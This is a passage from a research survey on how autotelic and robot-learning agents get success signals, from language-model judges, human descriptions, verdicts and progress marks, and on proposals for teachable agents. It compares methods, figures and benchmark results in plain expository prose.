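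*FailBench* includes an example of a failed self-check. A robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl was empty in every later frame. The model Gemma-4-31B judged the attempt a success, and the part of its reasoning meant to verify that answer described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl.

In their survey, Tayal and colleagues call this circularity the main difficulty with models that critique their own output. They cite evidence that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the generator's blind spots, and describe a remedy, which is to check the output against external evidence such as the results of running a program. CookingWorld could provide such a check because the game stores the true state, but somebody would have to write a rule for each goal.

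Another remedy is to use a different model as the judge. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) tried this with language agents that carry out tasks on websites or with software tools. An agent told to find a supplier below a certain price might compare seven suppliers and find that the cheapest is just above the limit. It has failed, but its work is a good example of how to compare suppliers. GPT-4o-mini then writes a new goal that fits what the agent did, and Qwen2.5-72B, a model from a different developer, checks it.

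Human raters found 97.1% of the accepted goals correct on the web tasks, up from 94.1% with GPT-4o-mini alone. The improved method also discarded badly flawed attempts before relabelling, so the second model may not account for all of the improvement. Ding compared using two different models with using one model twice, and found that agents trained on the resulting data scored about 0.5 percentage points higher with two models, a difference only slightly larger than the variation between runs. A fallback rule also accepted some goals based only on the first model's confidence.

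Relabelling was still worthwhile. Agents trained with it scored 7.6 to 11.4 points higher than agents trained only on successful attempts, and relabelling 3,000 attempts cost $2.98. These agents imitated a fixed set of relabelled attempts, so they could not seek out the judge's mistakes the way an agent trained on the judge's rewards can.

Different models also make the same errors more often than they would if their errors were independent. If two judges are each wrong a quarter of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 14% of the attempts that at least one gets wrong. For Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, the two best judges in *FailBench*, the overlap was 27%. A majority vote among the top three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone and the roughly 0.83 that independent errors would have given.

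*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) describes a more demanding check. A model writes a new task to fit a failed attempt, and the agent must then carry it out from the beginning. About half of the failed attempts became successes. The other half may include false descriptions, as well as true descriptions of things the agent couldn't do a second time.

### Judging from camera images

Robots don't get a text record of what happened, as agents in some games do, so the judge has to work from images. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, used GPT-5.5, without further training, to judge robot arms learning from scratch. The model receives three images, one each of the starting scene, the finished task and a moment of the attempt, and outputs 1 or 0. The image of the finished task comes from a video generator, which the researchers adapted to each task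 with three to five expert videos.

The first test of the judge used 20 images of a robot turning a tap, half of them successes. GPT-5.5 was right every time with the two reference images, but only 42% of the time without them. The perfect score should be read with some caution, because a judge that rejects all ten failures could still have a false positive rate of up to about 28%.

In all of these images, the arm was in nearly the same position as in the expert's video. In another 20 images, where the arm was somewhere else, GPT-5.5 recognised only 2 of 10 successes and accepted 2 of 10 failures as successes. Its true and false positive rates were therefore equal, so J, the measure from the analysis of noisy rewards, was zero, and an agent could learn nothing from these verdicts.

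Liu and colleagues therefore use a small network to choose which frame, if any, GPT-5.5 judges. The network compares every frame of the attempt with frames of the finished task. If none is similar enough, the attempt gets no success reward and GPT-5.5 isn't used. Otherwise, GPT-5.5 judges the most similar frame. The agent also earns a bonus for following the generated video, which leads it towards frames that GPT-5.5 can judge.

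This method beat five reward systems based on specially trained models, including Robometer, on all 12 simulated tasks. The comparison doesn't isolate the judge's effect, because the other systems lacked this method's bonus. Tests that removed one part of the method at a time are more informative. With the bonus alone, the arm could earn high rewards by copying the expert's movements without moving the object. When GPT-5.5 judged the last frame of every attempt instead of a selected frame, its verdicts were less accurate and the agent learned less.

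An autotelic agent would have trouble supplying the references, because no expert video exists for a goal it has just made up. After it has succeeded once, it could use its own final image as the reference, but something has to recognise that first success without one.

General models have been much less successful as the only source of reward. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), robots learned from scratch without demonstrations or true rewards. They succeeded at least half the time on seven tasks when GPT-5 supplied the rewards, on five with Gemini, and on 24 with a model trained to supply rewards.

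General models look better in other tests. *TOPReward* (2026) computes its score from the probabilities a model assigns to possible outputs, rather than from a yes-or-no answer. On 150 successes and 129 failures, Qwen3-VL-32B, with no training as a judge, scored a random success above a random failure about 96.5% of the time. The best judge in *FailBench* had a balanced accuracy of only 0.77, but *TOPReward* measured how well the model ranks attempts. A reward of 0 or 1 also requires a threshold, and the right threshold may differ between robots and tasks. The attempts in the *TOPReward* test also all came from one robotics platform, while the 2,197 in *FailBench* came from 14 sources.

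The accuracy of a model's judgments also depends heavily on the visible evidence. In *FailBench*, models did well when they could judge the outcome from which object had moved, but no model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether two parts are touching. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to judge that the task had succeeded. Longer reasoning did not solve this, since Gemma-4-31B's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones. Cropping the images to the part needed to judge the outcome raised Gemini's balanced accuracy by 2.3 points.

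### SIMA 2: learning from the model's scores

Google DeepMind's SIMA Team combined a model-supplied reward with a much more capable agent in *SIMA 2* (2025). The agent is a version of Gemini that plays 3D video games from the screen image, using keyboard and mouse actions. The team let it practise in ASKA, a survival game excluded from its earlier training. A separate Gemini model set tasks, and another scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts.

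The score reflects whether the agent reached the goal and also penalises unnecessary actions. The team adjusted the scoring prompt until the scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of attempts in a small dataset. This agreement supports using the scores to rank attempts, but it doesn't show how often an attempt that scores above 50 actually succeeded.

The agent initially scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. However, the same judge supplied the rewards and measured the improvement. If it tended to accept near misses, the agent could have raised its score by producing more of them. The agent and the judge are also both Gemini models, so they might make the same mistakes, such as taking the same building for a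 rain collector.

The agent's progress in the game provided a more independent check. After the agent had practised on tasks that Gemini set, people instructed it step by step through ASKA's technology tree, the order in which players unlock tools and buildings. The agent got much further than before practising and built a shelter within an hour. A lenient judge can't make a shelter appear in the game, so at least some of the improvement was real. The result doesn't measure the judge's error rate, and an agent can improve even if many of its rewards are wrong.

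### A stand-in for human culture

Colas and colleagues present LMA3's language model as a crude model of human culture. They argue that an agent learning alone can't be expected to arrive at the goals people care about, and that current agents need far too many episodes for a person to keep up with them. A language model has learned from a lot of text about what people do and want, so its descriptions can pass some of that knowledge to the agent.

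The goals that LMA3 collected give the argument some support. "Waste food" and "tidy up the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer" use ideas not in the game's vocabulary, so IMAGINE could not have produced them by swapping words between sentences it already had.

The language model has no experience of the learner's world, though it does receive a transcript of every episode. The describer receives each transcript without any record of earlier ones, so it cannot distinguish the first time the learner slices a potato from the thousandth. A parent, by contrast, might cheer the first time a child uses a spoon and soon stop mentioning it. Colas and colleagues recognise this gap and suggest that the agent should track its own progress and use it to steer the descriptions towards harder goals.

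A kitchen is about the easiest setting for a language model to judge, because people have written so much about kitchens. In a less familiar world, common sense could mislead the judge. For example, in a game where lamps grow when watered, a language model might reject a true success because it seems impossible. A household can also have its own names for things and its own standard of tidiness, and a general model has no access to either unless someone puts them in the prompt.

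The prompt has a large influence. When the researchers switched to their more abstract examples, the agent collected more goals that combined several actions. LMA3 therefore received some of its culture from the few people who wrote its examples. That could be useful, because rewriting a handful of examples is far less work than describing 10,000 episodes.

The researchers built most of the 69 test goals from the game's commands, so the goals are weak evidence of whether the model's choices match what people care about. A better test would be to have people describe the same episodes and compare their descriptions with the model's.

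## People as annotators of goal achievement

People can replace both the script and the language model. They have mostly done so by watching recordings and writing a sentence about what happened, judging whether the agent reached a given goal, or marking when something went right or wrong.

### Sentences from strangers

*Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) came closest to replacing the scripted partner with people. Its method, LOReL, starts from 3,000 recordings of a robot arm at a desk with two drawers and a cabinet. The recordings came from another project, where the arm was learning by trial and error, so in many of them it achieves little. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, watched the recordings and wrote two sentences about each. The 6,000 sentences contained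 1,699 different wordings.

The workers had to phrase each sentence as a command and describe only what the robot had completed. If the arm tried to pick up a marker and missed, they were supposed to write "reach to the marker". If it achieved nothing, they could write "do nothing". Each description could therefore also serve as a goal, like those from IMAGINE's partner.

The classifier takes an image from the start of an episode, a later image and a sentence, and estimates whether the change between the images matches the sentence. Its positive examples pair images from the first and last quarters of an episode with the sentence a worker wrote about that episode. The workers never listed what the robot had failed to do, so Nair and colleagues made negative examples by pairing a sentence with images from an episode that had a different sentence, and by swapping the start and end images of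 an episode so that an opening drawer appeared to close.

Like IMAGINE's subtraction, LOReL's mismatched pairs treat a sentence as false of an episode if nobody used it to describe that episode. But IMAGINE's partner gives every true sentence on its list, while a LOReL worker writes only one. LOReL is therefore close to an experiment the IMAGINE paper doesn't include, in which the partner gives one true sentence and every other goal counts as a failure.

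Nair and colleagues acknowledge that this produces some false negatives. In their list of the 25 most common sentences, "open the drawer" appears 55 times, but other sentences that describe opening a drawer, such as "open the left drawer" and "open left drawer", appear 367 times. If each of the 1,600 episodes kept for training had two sentences, at least 12% of the mismatched negatives for "open the drawer" would be false. With equal numbers of positives and mismatched negatives, the formula 1/(1 + r) gives an output of about 0.90 when a drawer has opened. Balancing the examples should therefore let the classifier still recognise success at this goal despite the omissions.

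The swapped images cause a different error. A stapler that has moved from left to right has still moved if the images are swapped, so "move the stapler" gets false negatives. Swapping helped anyway, as the robot's success rates show:

| Task (ten trials each) | Full method | No swapped images | "Do nothing" episodes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left drawer | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| Open the right drawer | 40% | 0% | 20% |
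| Move the stapler | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Reach the marker | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Reach the cabinet | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Average | 66% | 36% | 26% |

For almost half of the episodes, the workers wrote that the robot did nothing or that they couldn't tell what it was doing, and LOReL works much better without these episodes. An untrained agent learning from scratch would produce even more of them.

LOReL handles free wording fairly well because it encodes sentences with DistilBERT, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. In a simulation where a script generated the training sentences, success fell from 56% on the original commands to 46% on creative rephrasings by nine volunteers. With an encoder trained from scratch, success fell from 40% to 21%.

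LOReL used its learned rewards for planning, not to train a policy. The robot predicted the images that various movements would lead to and chose the movements whose predicted results the classifier scored highest. This search can favour movements that the classifier wrongly scores as successes. Nobody described the robot's new behaviour afterwards, so there was no new training data to correct these errors.

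### Verdicts, and how far raters agree

Most other projects have told people the goal and asked whether it was achieved. For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group built the Playroom, a simulated set of rooms with toys and furniture. One person types an instruction, such as "take the white robot and place it on the bed", and another person or an agent tries to follow it. Raters skipped through recordings and marked each as successful or unsuccessful. In the successful ones, they also marked when success first occurred.

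In episodes where people had followed the instructions, individual raters' verdicts matched the majority verdict 87.6% of the time. This overstates agreement because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. If each episode had three raters, any two would have agreed only 75% of the time. Some disagreements came from vague words such as "near" and others from misreading or inattention, but the group did not separate the two kinds.

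DeepMind later tested its raters on episodes with known answers, and *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) reports that their balanced accuracy was close to 90%. LMA3's language model did about as well, though it had the easier task of judging text. Human verdicts can therefore be just as misleading as the model's when successes are rare, although raters probably make fewer mistakes on obvious failures than on near misses.

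The Playroom researchers also trained a model to predict the verdicts, using only episodes in which people tried to follow the instructions. Its balanced accuracy was 82% on new human episodes but 62% on episodes from their best agent. People succeeded 93% of the time, so the model trained on few failures, and probably on few that resembled an agent's.

The researchers first trained their agents to imitate people, rather than training them on verdicts, because verdicts on a poor agent are nearly all the same. The information in a verdict can't exceed its entropy, which measures how unpredictable it is. If an agent succeeds half the time, the limit is 1 bit per verdict. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the limit is about 0.011 bits, and a rater has to watch about a thousand attempts to see one success.

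### Turning marks into a reward

Two years later, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) started with an agent that had already learned by imitation. People gave it tasks in five-minute sessions, and raters marked its progress and mistakes on the recordings. When the agent was told to put an orange duck on a shelf in the bedroom, for example, raters gave a positive mark if it picked up the duck, entered the bedroom or put the duck on the shelf, and a negative mark if it picked up something else or wandered into another room.

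Raters made 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 sessions, or about 14 per session. Some sessions showed people instead of agents. Most sessions had only one rater, so the data contain little evidence of how much raters would agree on where to put a mark.

The reward model learns a utility U, a number that depends on everything seen and said up to a given moment. Training compares pairs of moments from the same session, t₁ and a later t₂. The loss depends on the marks between them:

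- with only positive marks, it is −log σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁)), which is small if U has risen;
- with only negative marks, it is −log σ(U(t₁) − U(t₂)), which is small if U has fallen;
- with no marks, it is a multiple of (U(t₂) − U(t₁))², which keeps U level;
- with both kinds of mark, training skips the pair.

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If U rises by 2 across a positive mark, σ(2) is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If U falls by 2 instead, the loss is 2.13.

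The reward at each step is the change in U. If the agent picks up the duck, drops it and picks it up again, U should rise, fall and rise again, so the agent should gain little by repeating this. Raters compare moments within a session, so they also don't have to rank two sessions with different rooms and tasks. For about a third of the episodes used in training, Abramson and colleagues added an artificial negative by swapping in an unrelated instruction or reply, much as Fake Conditioning does.

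An agent trained by reinforcement learning with this reward, alongside continued imitation, succeeded in 89% of live interactions. This was 93% of the rate for people in the same role, and significantly better than imitation alone. On a scripted test of putting one object next to another, the success rate roughly doubled.

Abramson and colleagues also trained agents on hand-written rewards for six tasks. These agents did well on those tasks but poorly on instructions that people had made up. A scripted reward can therefore be correct for every instruction it covers and still prepare an agent badly for what people ask.

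The marks are useful only for behaviour similar to what the raters have watched, so an improving agent needs new marks. For tower building, the team collected and marked 55,000 sessions and trained an agent, then collected and marked another 66,000 sessions from that agent and trained a second one. The second agent scored higher than people on the team's test for this task.

U measures whether things are improving but not whether a goal has been achieved. Picking up the duck and putting it on the shelf get the same positive mark. To relabel a stored episode, an autotelic agent would also need a rule for deciding when U is high enough to count as success.

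### Success as a question

Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, used human verdicts to fine-tune Flamingo, the model that Sumers and colleagues had used as a captioner. They turned the verdicts into questions about short clips, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" The answer is "yes" if the clip ends after the marked moment of success and "no" otherwise. One mark can therefore produce several labelled clips, including negatives from just before the agent succeeded. If several raters had judged an episode, the researchers used the majority verdict and the median of the times they marked.

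For the simulated household, they had 546,887 labelled episodes, which yielded 1,421,111 clips. They compared Flamingo with a model designed for this one environment, using balanced accuracy over whole episodes:

| Test | Specialised model | Fine-tuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| New episodes | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| New agents, familiar tasks | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| New agents, new tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% |

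Both models did well on familiar tasks, including rephrased versions, and on agents they had not trained on. They did much worse on new tasks, such as arranging objects in a square when the training data had only arcs and triangles. A balanced accuracy of 59.3% corresponds to a J of 0.19, while people reach about 88%, a J of 0.76. Half a million human verdicts were therefore not enough to train the model to judge reliably whether new goals had been achieved, which an agent that imagines goals would need.

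The second domain was a real robot arm that inserted and removed gears of three sizes. Annotators labelled each of 101,789 demonstrations for all six tasks, so together they acted as an exhaustive partner with six possible sentences. Labelling for all 192 sentences of IMAGINE's partner would take 32 times as many judgements per episode.

From the usual camera, specialised models were more accurate (97–99%) than Flamingo (82–96%). When Du, Konyushkova and colleagues switched to a different camera, Flamingo's accuracy on the six tasks was 76–91%, while the specialised models' fell to 51–86%. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene lowered Flamingo's accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but lowered a specialised model's by up to 27 points. For one task, they also trained policies on the demonstrations each kind of model accepted. The policies trained on Flamingo's selection succeeded 30% of the time,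 and those trained on the specialised model's selection succeeded 33% of the time.

The third domain was Ego4D, a collection of videos that people recorded with wearable cameras during everyday activities. Annotators had marked when an object changed state, and clips from before the change served as negatives. Flamingo's balanced accuracy was 99% on the training videos but only 62% on new ones, so it had largely failed to generalize.

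### Human labels in newer robot reward models

Newer reward models start from stronger vision-language models, but their developers still lack examples of failure. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models to score a robot's attempt from 1 to 5. One of their data sources, RoboArena, contains real failures that people had scored, but the other recordings are almost all successes. For these, the researchers used language and vision-language models to write new instructions that the video fulfils only partly or not at all. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot could then serve as a failed attempt to clean the pot. This is hindsight relabelling in reverse, because it turns successes into failures. The researchers also created failures by cutting successful videos short.

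People checked every example in the test set. The smaller of the two models was off by 0.85 points on average when trained on all the data, and by 1.45 points when trained without the artificial failures. On RoboArena episodes alone, the error was about 0.8 with or without them. Human scores of real failures were enough for the setting they came from, but the model needed the artificial failures to judge other robots and scenes.

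Lee and colleagues also compared a learned reward directly with a human one. They fine-tuned a robot's policy on two tasks, and either a person or a model judged each episode. These are the success rates over 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
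| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The person gave only a yes or no after each episode. Training lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 per episode, so the person gave at least 86 verdicts. This is little work for such a large improvement, but the policy had already trained on many demonstrations. On the first task, training with the person led to 15 successes, against 10 with RoboReward, so part of the difference could be chance.

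The benefit of training reward models on labels looks smaller in *Large Reward Models* (2026), which compares four reward models in simulation. Policies succeeded 51% of the time with TOPReward, which was not trained as a judge, 53% with RoboReward, 57% with Robometer and 59% with the paper's own model. Each result comes from a single training run, so the order could easily change. Liu and colleagues argue that models trained to predict detailed rewards need extensive annotation and are worse at guiding agents that learn from scratch, as LE2 and IMAGINE do.

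Annotators can also combine descriptions with timestamps. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), annotators divided 3,156 robot episodes into named stages, such as "grasp" and "scan", and marked the frames in which something went wrong. A formula turns these labels into a progress score. Suppose one stage takes progress from 0.25 to 0.50 over 100 frames, and the robot makes a mistake from frame 40 to frame 60. The score rises to 0.35, falls to 0.30 during the mistake, then rises twice as fast as before, reaching 0.50 at frame 100. The formula, rather than the annotators, determines how much progress is lost during a mistake. All the episodes end in success, so the data contain recoveries but no complete failures.

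### What each kind of label costs

None of these studies directly compared how long people take to give descriptions, verdicts and marks, but DeepMind's figures allow a rough estimate for verdicts. Evaluating one agent live took about 2,200 five-minute sessions, or 183 hours. Judging recordings of 1,600 episodes took less than a sixth of that time, about 30 hours, or little more than a minute per episode. Annotators probably spend most of that minute watching, in which case writing a short description would add little time.

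| Label | Must the annotator know the goal? | Largest collection | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | no | 6,000 sentences | which other sentences are false |
| Verdict with moment of success | yes | 546,887 episodes | whether other goals were achieved |
| Marks of progress | yes | 5.1 million marks | whether the goal was fully achieved |

A description can carry more information than a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent achieved its goal. The two most common wordings of the most frequent outcome in LOReL's data, opening the left drawer, make up about 8% of the sentences. Learning that this outcome occurred provides almost 4 bits of information, and learning of a rarer one provides more. A verdict provides at most 1 bit on average, and far less if the agent nearly always fails.

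Descriptions should also produce fewer false positives for rare goals. Someone who writes "open the left drawer" has usually just seen a drawer open, whereas a rater who checks that goal after every episode has many chances to accept a failure by mistake. But Nair and colleagues did not measure how accurate their workers' sentences were.

Verdicts are better for a robot with one job because every label concerns that job, while descriptions are more useful for an agent that may want to pursue any of the outcomes later. Marks are most useful for long tasks, where a single verdict at the end doesn't show which part went wrong.

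### Live descriptions

No autotelic agent discussed here learned from people describing its behaviour live. LE2 and IMAGINE got their descriptions from scripts, and LMA3 got them from a language model. In the human studies, the agents did not choose their own goals, and people mostly supplied the training labels from recordings, apart from the person who judged RoboReward's two tasks. Others may have trained an autotelic agent on live human descriptions, but these studies provide no evidence of how well that would work.

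The number of descriptions doesn't look like the main obstacle. IMAGINE's reward function reached an F1 of 0.98 with data from 50,000 episodes, and the agent still learned reasonably well when its partner described only 10% of episodes. That would be 5,000 descriptions, fewer than LOReL's workers wrote, and they would take just under 100 hours at a little over a minute each. The agent wouldn't have to wait for a description after each episode, because it updates its classifier every 1,200 episodes. A person could describe a sample of 120 recordings in a few hours before each update.

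A person would write one or two sentences where the script lists everything, but LOReL's results suggest that a classifier can learn from such incomplete descriptions if its training examples are balanced. It is less clear how a person's descriptions would change over time. LOReL's workers described separate videos, so their sentences can't show what someone stops mentioning after watching the same agent open the same drawer many times.

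## The proposal for teachable autotelic agents

A partner who only describes outcomes can't tell an agent about things it has never done. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 AI agents alone on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with no task except to be curious. Twelve noted down a way of combining jumping and moving that agents used to climb onto raised platforms. The thirteenth never noted it down, never stood on a platform, and spent most of its time laying out blocks in shapes such as a butterfly and a sailboat. A partner describing its behaviour could have told it about these shapes, but not about climbing.

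*Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, which Sigaud and colleagues first released as *Towards Teachable Autonomous Agents*, calls for agents that can use a hint in such a situation and still choose their own goals.

### Between obedience and independence

The argument starts from a conflict between autonomy and usefulness. An agent that ignored people's needs would probably be useless. An agent that learns only from teaching needs somebody to keep watching its progress and supplying new tasks. Untrained people also don't give rewards and demonstrations in the form that learning algorithms require. Ordinary autotelic agents need no such supervision, but Sigaud and colleagues consider them "not teachable at all".

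An agent that has its own goals and also listens to a tutor would need a rule for deciding when to drop its own goal for the tutor's. The proposal suggests that different settings of this rule would give agents something like a personality, with some easier to teach than others.

The claim that self-directed agents can't be steered is less convincing for agents built on language models. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) points out that the goals such an agent invents are always constrained by its implementation or its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives. A designer can therefore steer it with one sentence. But the proposal is mainly about help that adapts to what the agent has learned so far, which a fixed sentence doesn't do.

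### What the child studies support

Sigaud and colleagues take their model of good teaching from guided play. *Accessing the Inaccessible* distinguishes guided play, in which an adult chooses or arranges the setting and the child directs what happens there, from free play, in which the child both starts and directs the activity.

Most of their detail comes from a 1976 study by Wood and colleagues, in which a tutor helped 30 children aged three to five build a pyramid from interlocking wooden blocks. The task takes at least 15 actions, and the children needed about 40. Younger children couldn't build the pyramid alone, but they took apart correct pairs of blocks less often than incorrect ones, so they apparently recognised a partial solution before they could produce one. The children imitated the tutor only when they could already perform the action fairly well.

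These observations support two parts of the proposal. A learner that can judge success before it can achieve it resembles an agent whose reward function recognizes success before its policy can produce it, as IMAGINE's did when the agent first tried to water plants. If children use a demonstration to work out the goal, an agent that represents goals is a better candidate for teaching than one that copies movements.

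The study gives less support to the middle way itself. The tutor had already decided that the children would build a pyramid. Of the six kinds of help that Wood and colleagues list, three deal with children's tendency to follow their own goals: getting the child interested, keeping the child on the task and preventing frustration. An agent needs these three only if its designer has given it goals of its own, so they can't be a reason for giving it those goals.

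Sigaud and colleagues claim that guided discovery is more efficient, citing *The Theoretical and Methodological Opportunities Afforded by Guided Play With Young Children* (Yu, Shafto and colleagues, 2018). According to that review, the approach has advantages over both direct instruction and free play, but "guidance" covers so many practices that it is unclear which of them help.

A later meta-analysis, *Can guidance during play enhance children's learning and development in educational contexts?* (Skene, O'Farrelly and colleagues, 2022), is less favourable. The effects below are differences between group averages, measured in standard deviations.

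| Comparison | Studies | Advantage of guided play | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With free play | 12 | 0.68 | 0.23 to 1.12 |
| With direct instruction | 21 | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |

Guided play beat direct instruction on early maths, knowledge of shapes and switching between tasks, but not on literacy or social skills. The advantage was 0.41 in studies with up to 50 participants and 0.08 in larger ones, and many of the studies had a high risk of bias. *Guiding Preschool Play for Cultural Learning* also reports the psychologist David Geary's objection that children can learn school skills such as reading only through repeated instruction.

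The child studies are therefore decent evidence that guidance works better than leaving a learner alone, but weak evidence that it works better than instruction. Even the stronger finding applies to agents only by analogy. The proposal's boldest claim is that interaction with caregivers may be necessary for sophisticated intelligence. It rests on a tradition in psychology that goes back to Vygotsky, and Sigaud and colleagues present it only as a possibility. More direct support for the proposal comes from *Help Me Explore* (2022), where agents learned faster when a partner set a small share of their goals than when it set all of them.

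### The checklist

Sigaud and colleagues turn these observations into a list of properties for the learner, the tutor and the exchange between them. The learner should understand natural language, set its own goals, keep finding new ones, learn from few examples and build difficult skills from easier ones. The table gives the properties that matter most when the partner uses words, with invented examples from Playground.

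| Group | Property | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | Recognises teaching signals | It can tell whether the tutor is showing it how to water a cactus or just watering one |
| Learner | Internalises descriptions | It can describe its own behaviour when the tutor is away |
| Learner | Infers why something was said | It asks itself why the tutor mentioned the cactus and not the cat |
| Tutor | Keeps tasks within reach | It suggests growing a lion once the agent can carry food |
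| Exchange | The learner shows what it has understood | It asks a question, or tries the task so that the tutor can see its mistake |

People mark a demonstration as teaching with eye contact and exaggerated movements. Sigaud and colleagues cite research in which children generalised from a single such demonstration, but not in the same way from merely watching somebody act. Tasks "within reach" are those a learner can manage with help but not alone, which Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development. The tutor needs an idea of what the learner can already do to find these tasks, so modelling the learner is a separate item on the list.

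An agent that inferred why something was said would interpret what a speaker leaves unsaid differently. Sumers and colleagues illustrate the general idea with someone who says she ate "some of the cookies". This would be literally true if she had eaten them all, but then she would probably have said "all", so the listener concludes that some are left.

Suppose an agent succeeds at growing a lion in half of its episodes. While the partner still finds this new, it mentions 90% of the successes, so if it says nothing, the chance that the lion grew is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. Once the partner has lost interest and mentions only 10% of the successes, that chance is 0.45/0.95, or about 47%. IMAGINE labels both silences "not achieved". An agent with a model of its partner would treat the second silence as nearly uninformative.

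Sumers and colleagues warn that such inferences go wrong when the model of the speaker is inaccurate. An agent that mistook an attentive partner for a bored one would estimate the chance of success at 47% when it was really 9%. In their model, the listener reduces this risk by inferring the speaker's purpose along with the message.

### Three agents, and what they lack

The paper applies the checklist to IMAGINE and two agents that stack blocks. DECSTR learns to arrange the blocks before it learns any language, and GANGSTR extends it with a tutor that tracks the agent's skills and suggests goals.

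All three agents set their own goals and get some help in reaching them. In the IMAGINE and DECSTR experiments, the partner lays out the scene to make goals easier to achieve. Sigaud and colleagues call both agents teachable "in a very elementary way". They consider IMAGINE more teachable through language because its partner's descriptions influence what it practises, whereas DECSTR connects words to its skills only after acquiring them. GANGSTR's tutor comes closest to the checklist's idea of a tutor because it has a model of the learner.

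None of the three can learn from demonstrations meant to teach, and none is proficient in language, because all their sentences come from templates. Combining the three with agents that infer other people's beliefs and intentions would still not make them proficient in language. The scores may not be fully reliable, because the paper's table and text are inconsistent about whether IMAGINE internalises its partner's descriptions and whether GANGSTR's tutor teaches by acting on the task.

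IMAGINE's partner influences what the agent practises without intending to, because the agent builds all its goals from the partner's words. If the partner talks about animals and never about furniture, the agent will practise with animals. In the tests on held-out goals, the partner never used the word "flower", so the agent never set itself a goal that named one.

Sigaud and colleagues still say that IMAGINE lacks most of the tutoring properties, because its partner gives it no incentive to pursue one goal rather than another. Wood's tutor made sure that the children built a pyramid, but IMAGINE's partner has no such aim. It also doesn't track what the agent can do, and it describes grasping a cat the same way no matter how many times the agent has done it.

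I think this judgement is right, and there is a further reason for it. A partner can use silence to keep a goal off the agent's list, but not to remove it later. If the partner stops mentioning sofas after the agent has learned the word, the sofa goals stay on the list and only their training labels get worse, which a tutor who wanted the agent to move on would not have intended. For a partner to steer the agent by choosing what to describe, the agent would need to tell whether silence means "that didn't happen" or "that doesn't interest me".

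Some of the missing properties also belong to the script rather than to the agent. A person who chose descriptions to suit the agent's progress would satisfy several of the tutor items without any change to IMAGINE's code. The checklist can't show whether the agent would learn more from such a person.

### Taking the partner's voice inside

Colas and colleagues made a related case in their 2022 essay on internalising language and culture. They refer to Sigaud and colleagues' checklist of what an agent needs in order to be taught, but ask what an agent could do with language after the teacher has gone.

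The essay distinguishes two ways an agent can use language. It can extract information from the language it receives, as IMAGINE's reward function does when the word "red" makes it attend to colour, or it can produce language for itself. The essay identifies four kinds of producer in existing work: models that describe behaviour, propose plans, give explanations or invent goals, as IMAGINE does by swapping words. The essay also counts IMAGINE among the agents that have internalised a describer. That is reasonable, because running the reward function on every sentence the agent has learned yields a list of those it classifies as true, much like the list its partner would have given.

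The philosophical support comes from three views of what language does for thought. Daniel Dennett holds that exposure to language reorganises the brain, somewhat as new software changes what a computer can do. Peter Carruthers holds that inner speech lets separate parts of the mind exchange information. Andy Clark thinks language leaves the brain's basic operations unchanged but turns some hard problems into ones the brain can already solve. IMAGINE fits Clark's view best, since swapping a word makes it easy to invent a new goal, which is hard to do in terms of positions and sizes.

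Descriptions also pass on a culture's interests, because imagined goals reuse the categories the partner chose to name. Colas and colleagues think this can help or hinder agents. Knowing that knives are kept in kitchens saves a lot of searching, but inherited belief in an Earth-centred universe held astronomy back. They also warn that language models, which they propose as stand-ins for culture, carry false information and harmful biases. They want agents to test what they are told and to be able to correct the model. Their later agent, LMA3, which has a language model as its partner, cannot do this.

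*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) implements part of the idea. A vision-language model describes recorded behaviour, and a smaller model trained on these descriptions generates "inner speech" from the current state to guide the agent. But the agent imitates demonstrations and doesn't set its own goals.

### Objections and a later model

Sigaud and colleagues want the learner to have a theory of mind, meaning a model of what the tutor believes and wants. *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language* (2026) argues that children don't start with one. A child helping a bricklayer can become good at predicting what the bricklayer will want next without any notion of the bricklayer's beliefs. The adult wrongly assumes that the child thinks like an adult, and by acting on this assumption teaches the child to do so. If that is right, a model of the tutor's mind results from teaching and shouldn't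 be a requirement for teachable agents. The argument is theoretical, but it suggests a simpler design in which the agent only predicts the tutor's next request.

*LLMs and the ZPD* (2026) argues that large language models use language to take part in practices, not to represent things, and that they still have to be taught to think with symbols. This would weaken the hope in both proposals that these models can supply what template-based agents lack. Sigaud and colleagues concede a similar point about IMAGINE and DECSTR, whose words point to things but don't form a system of symbols.

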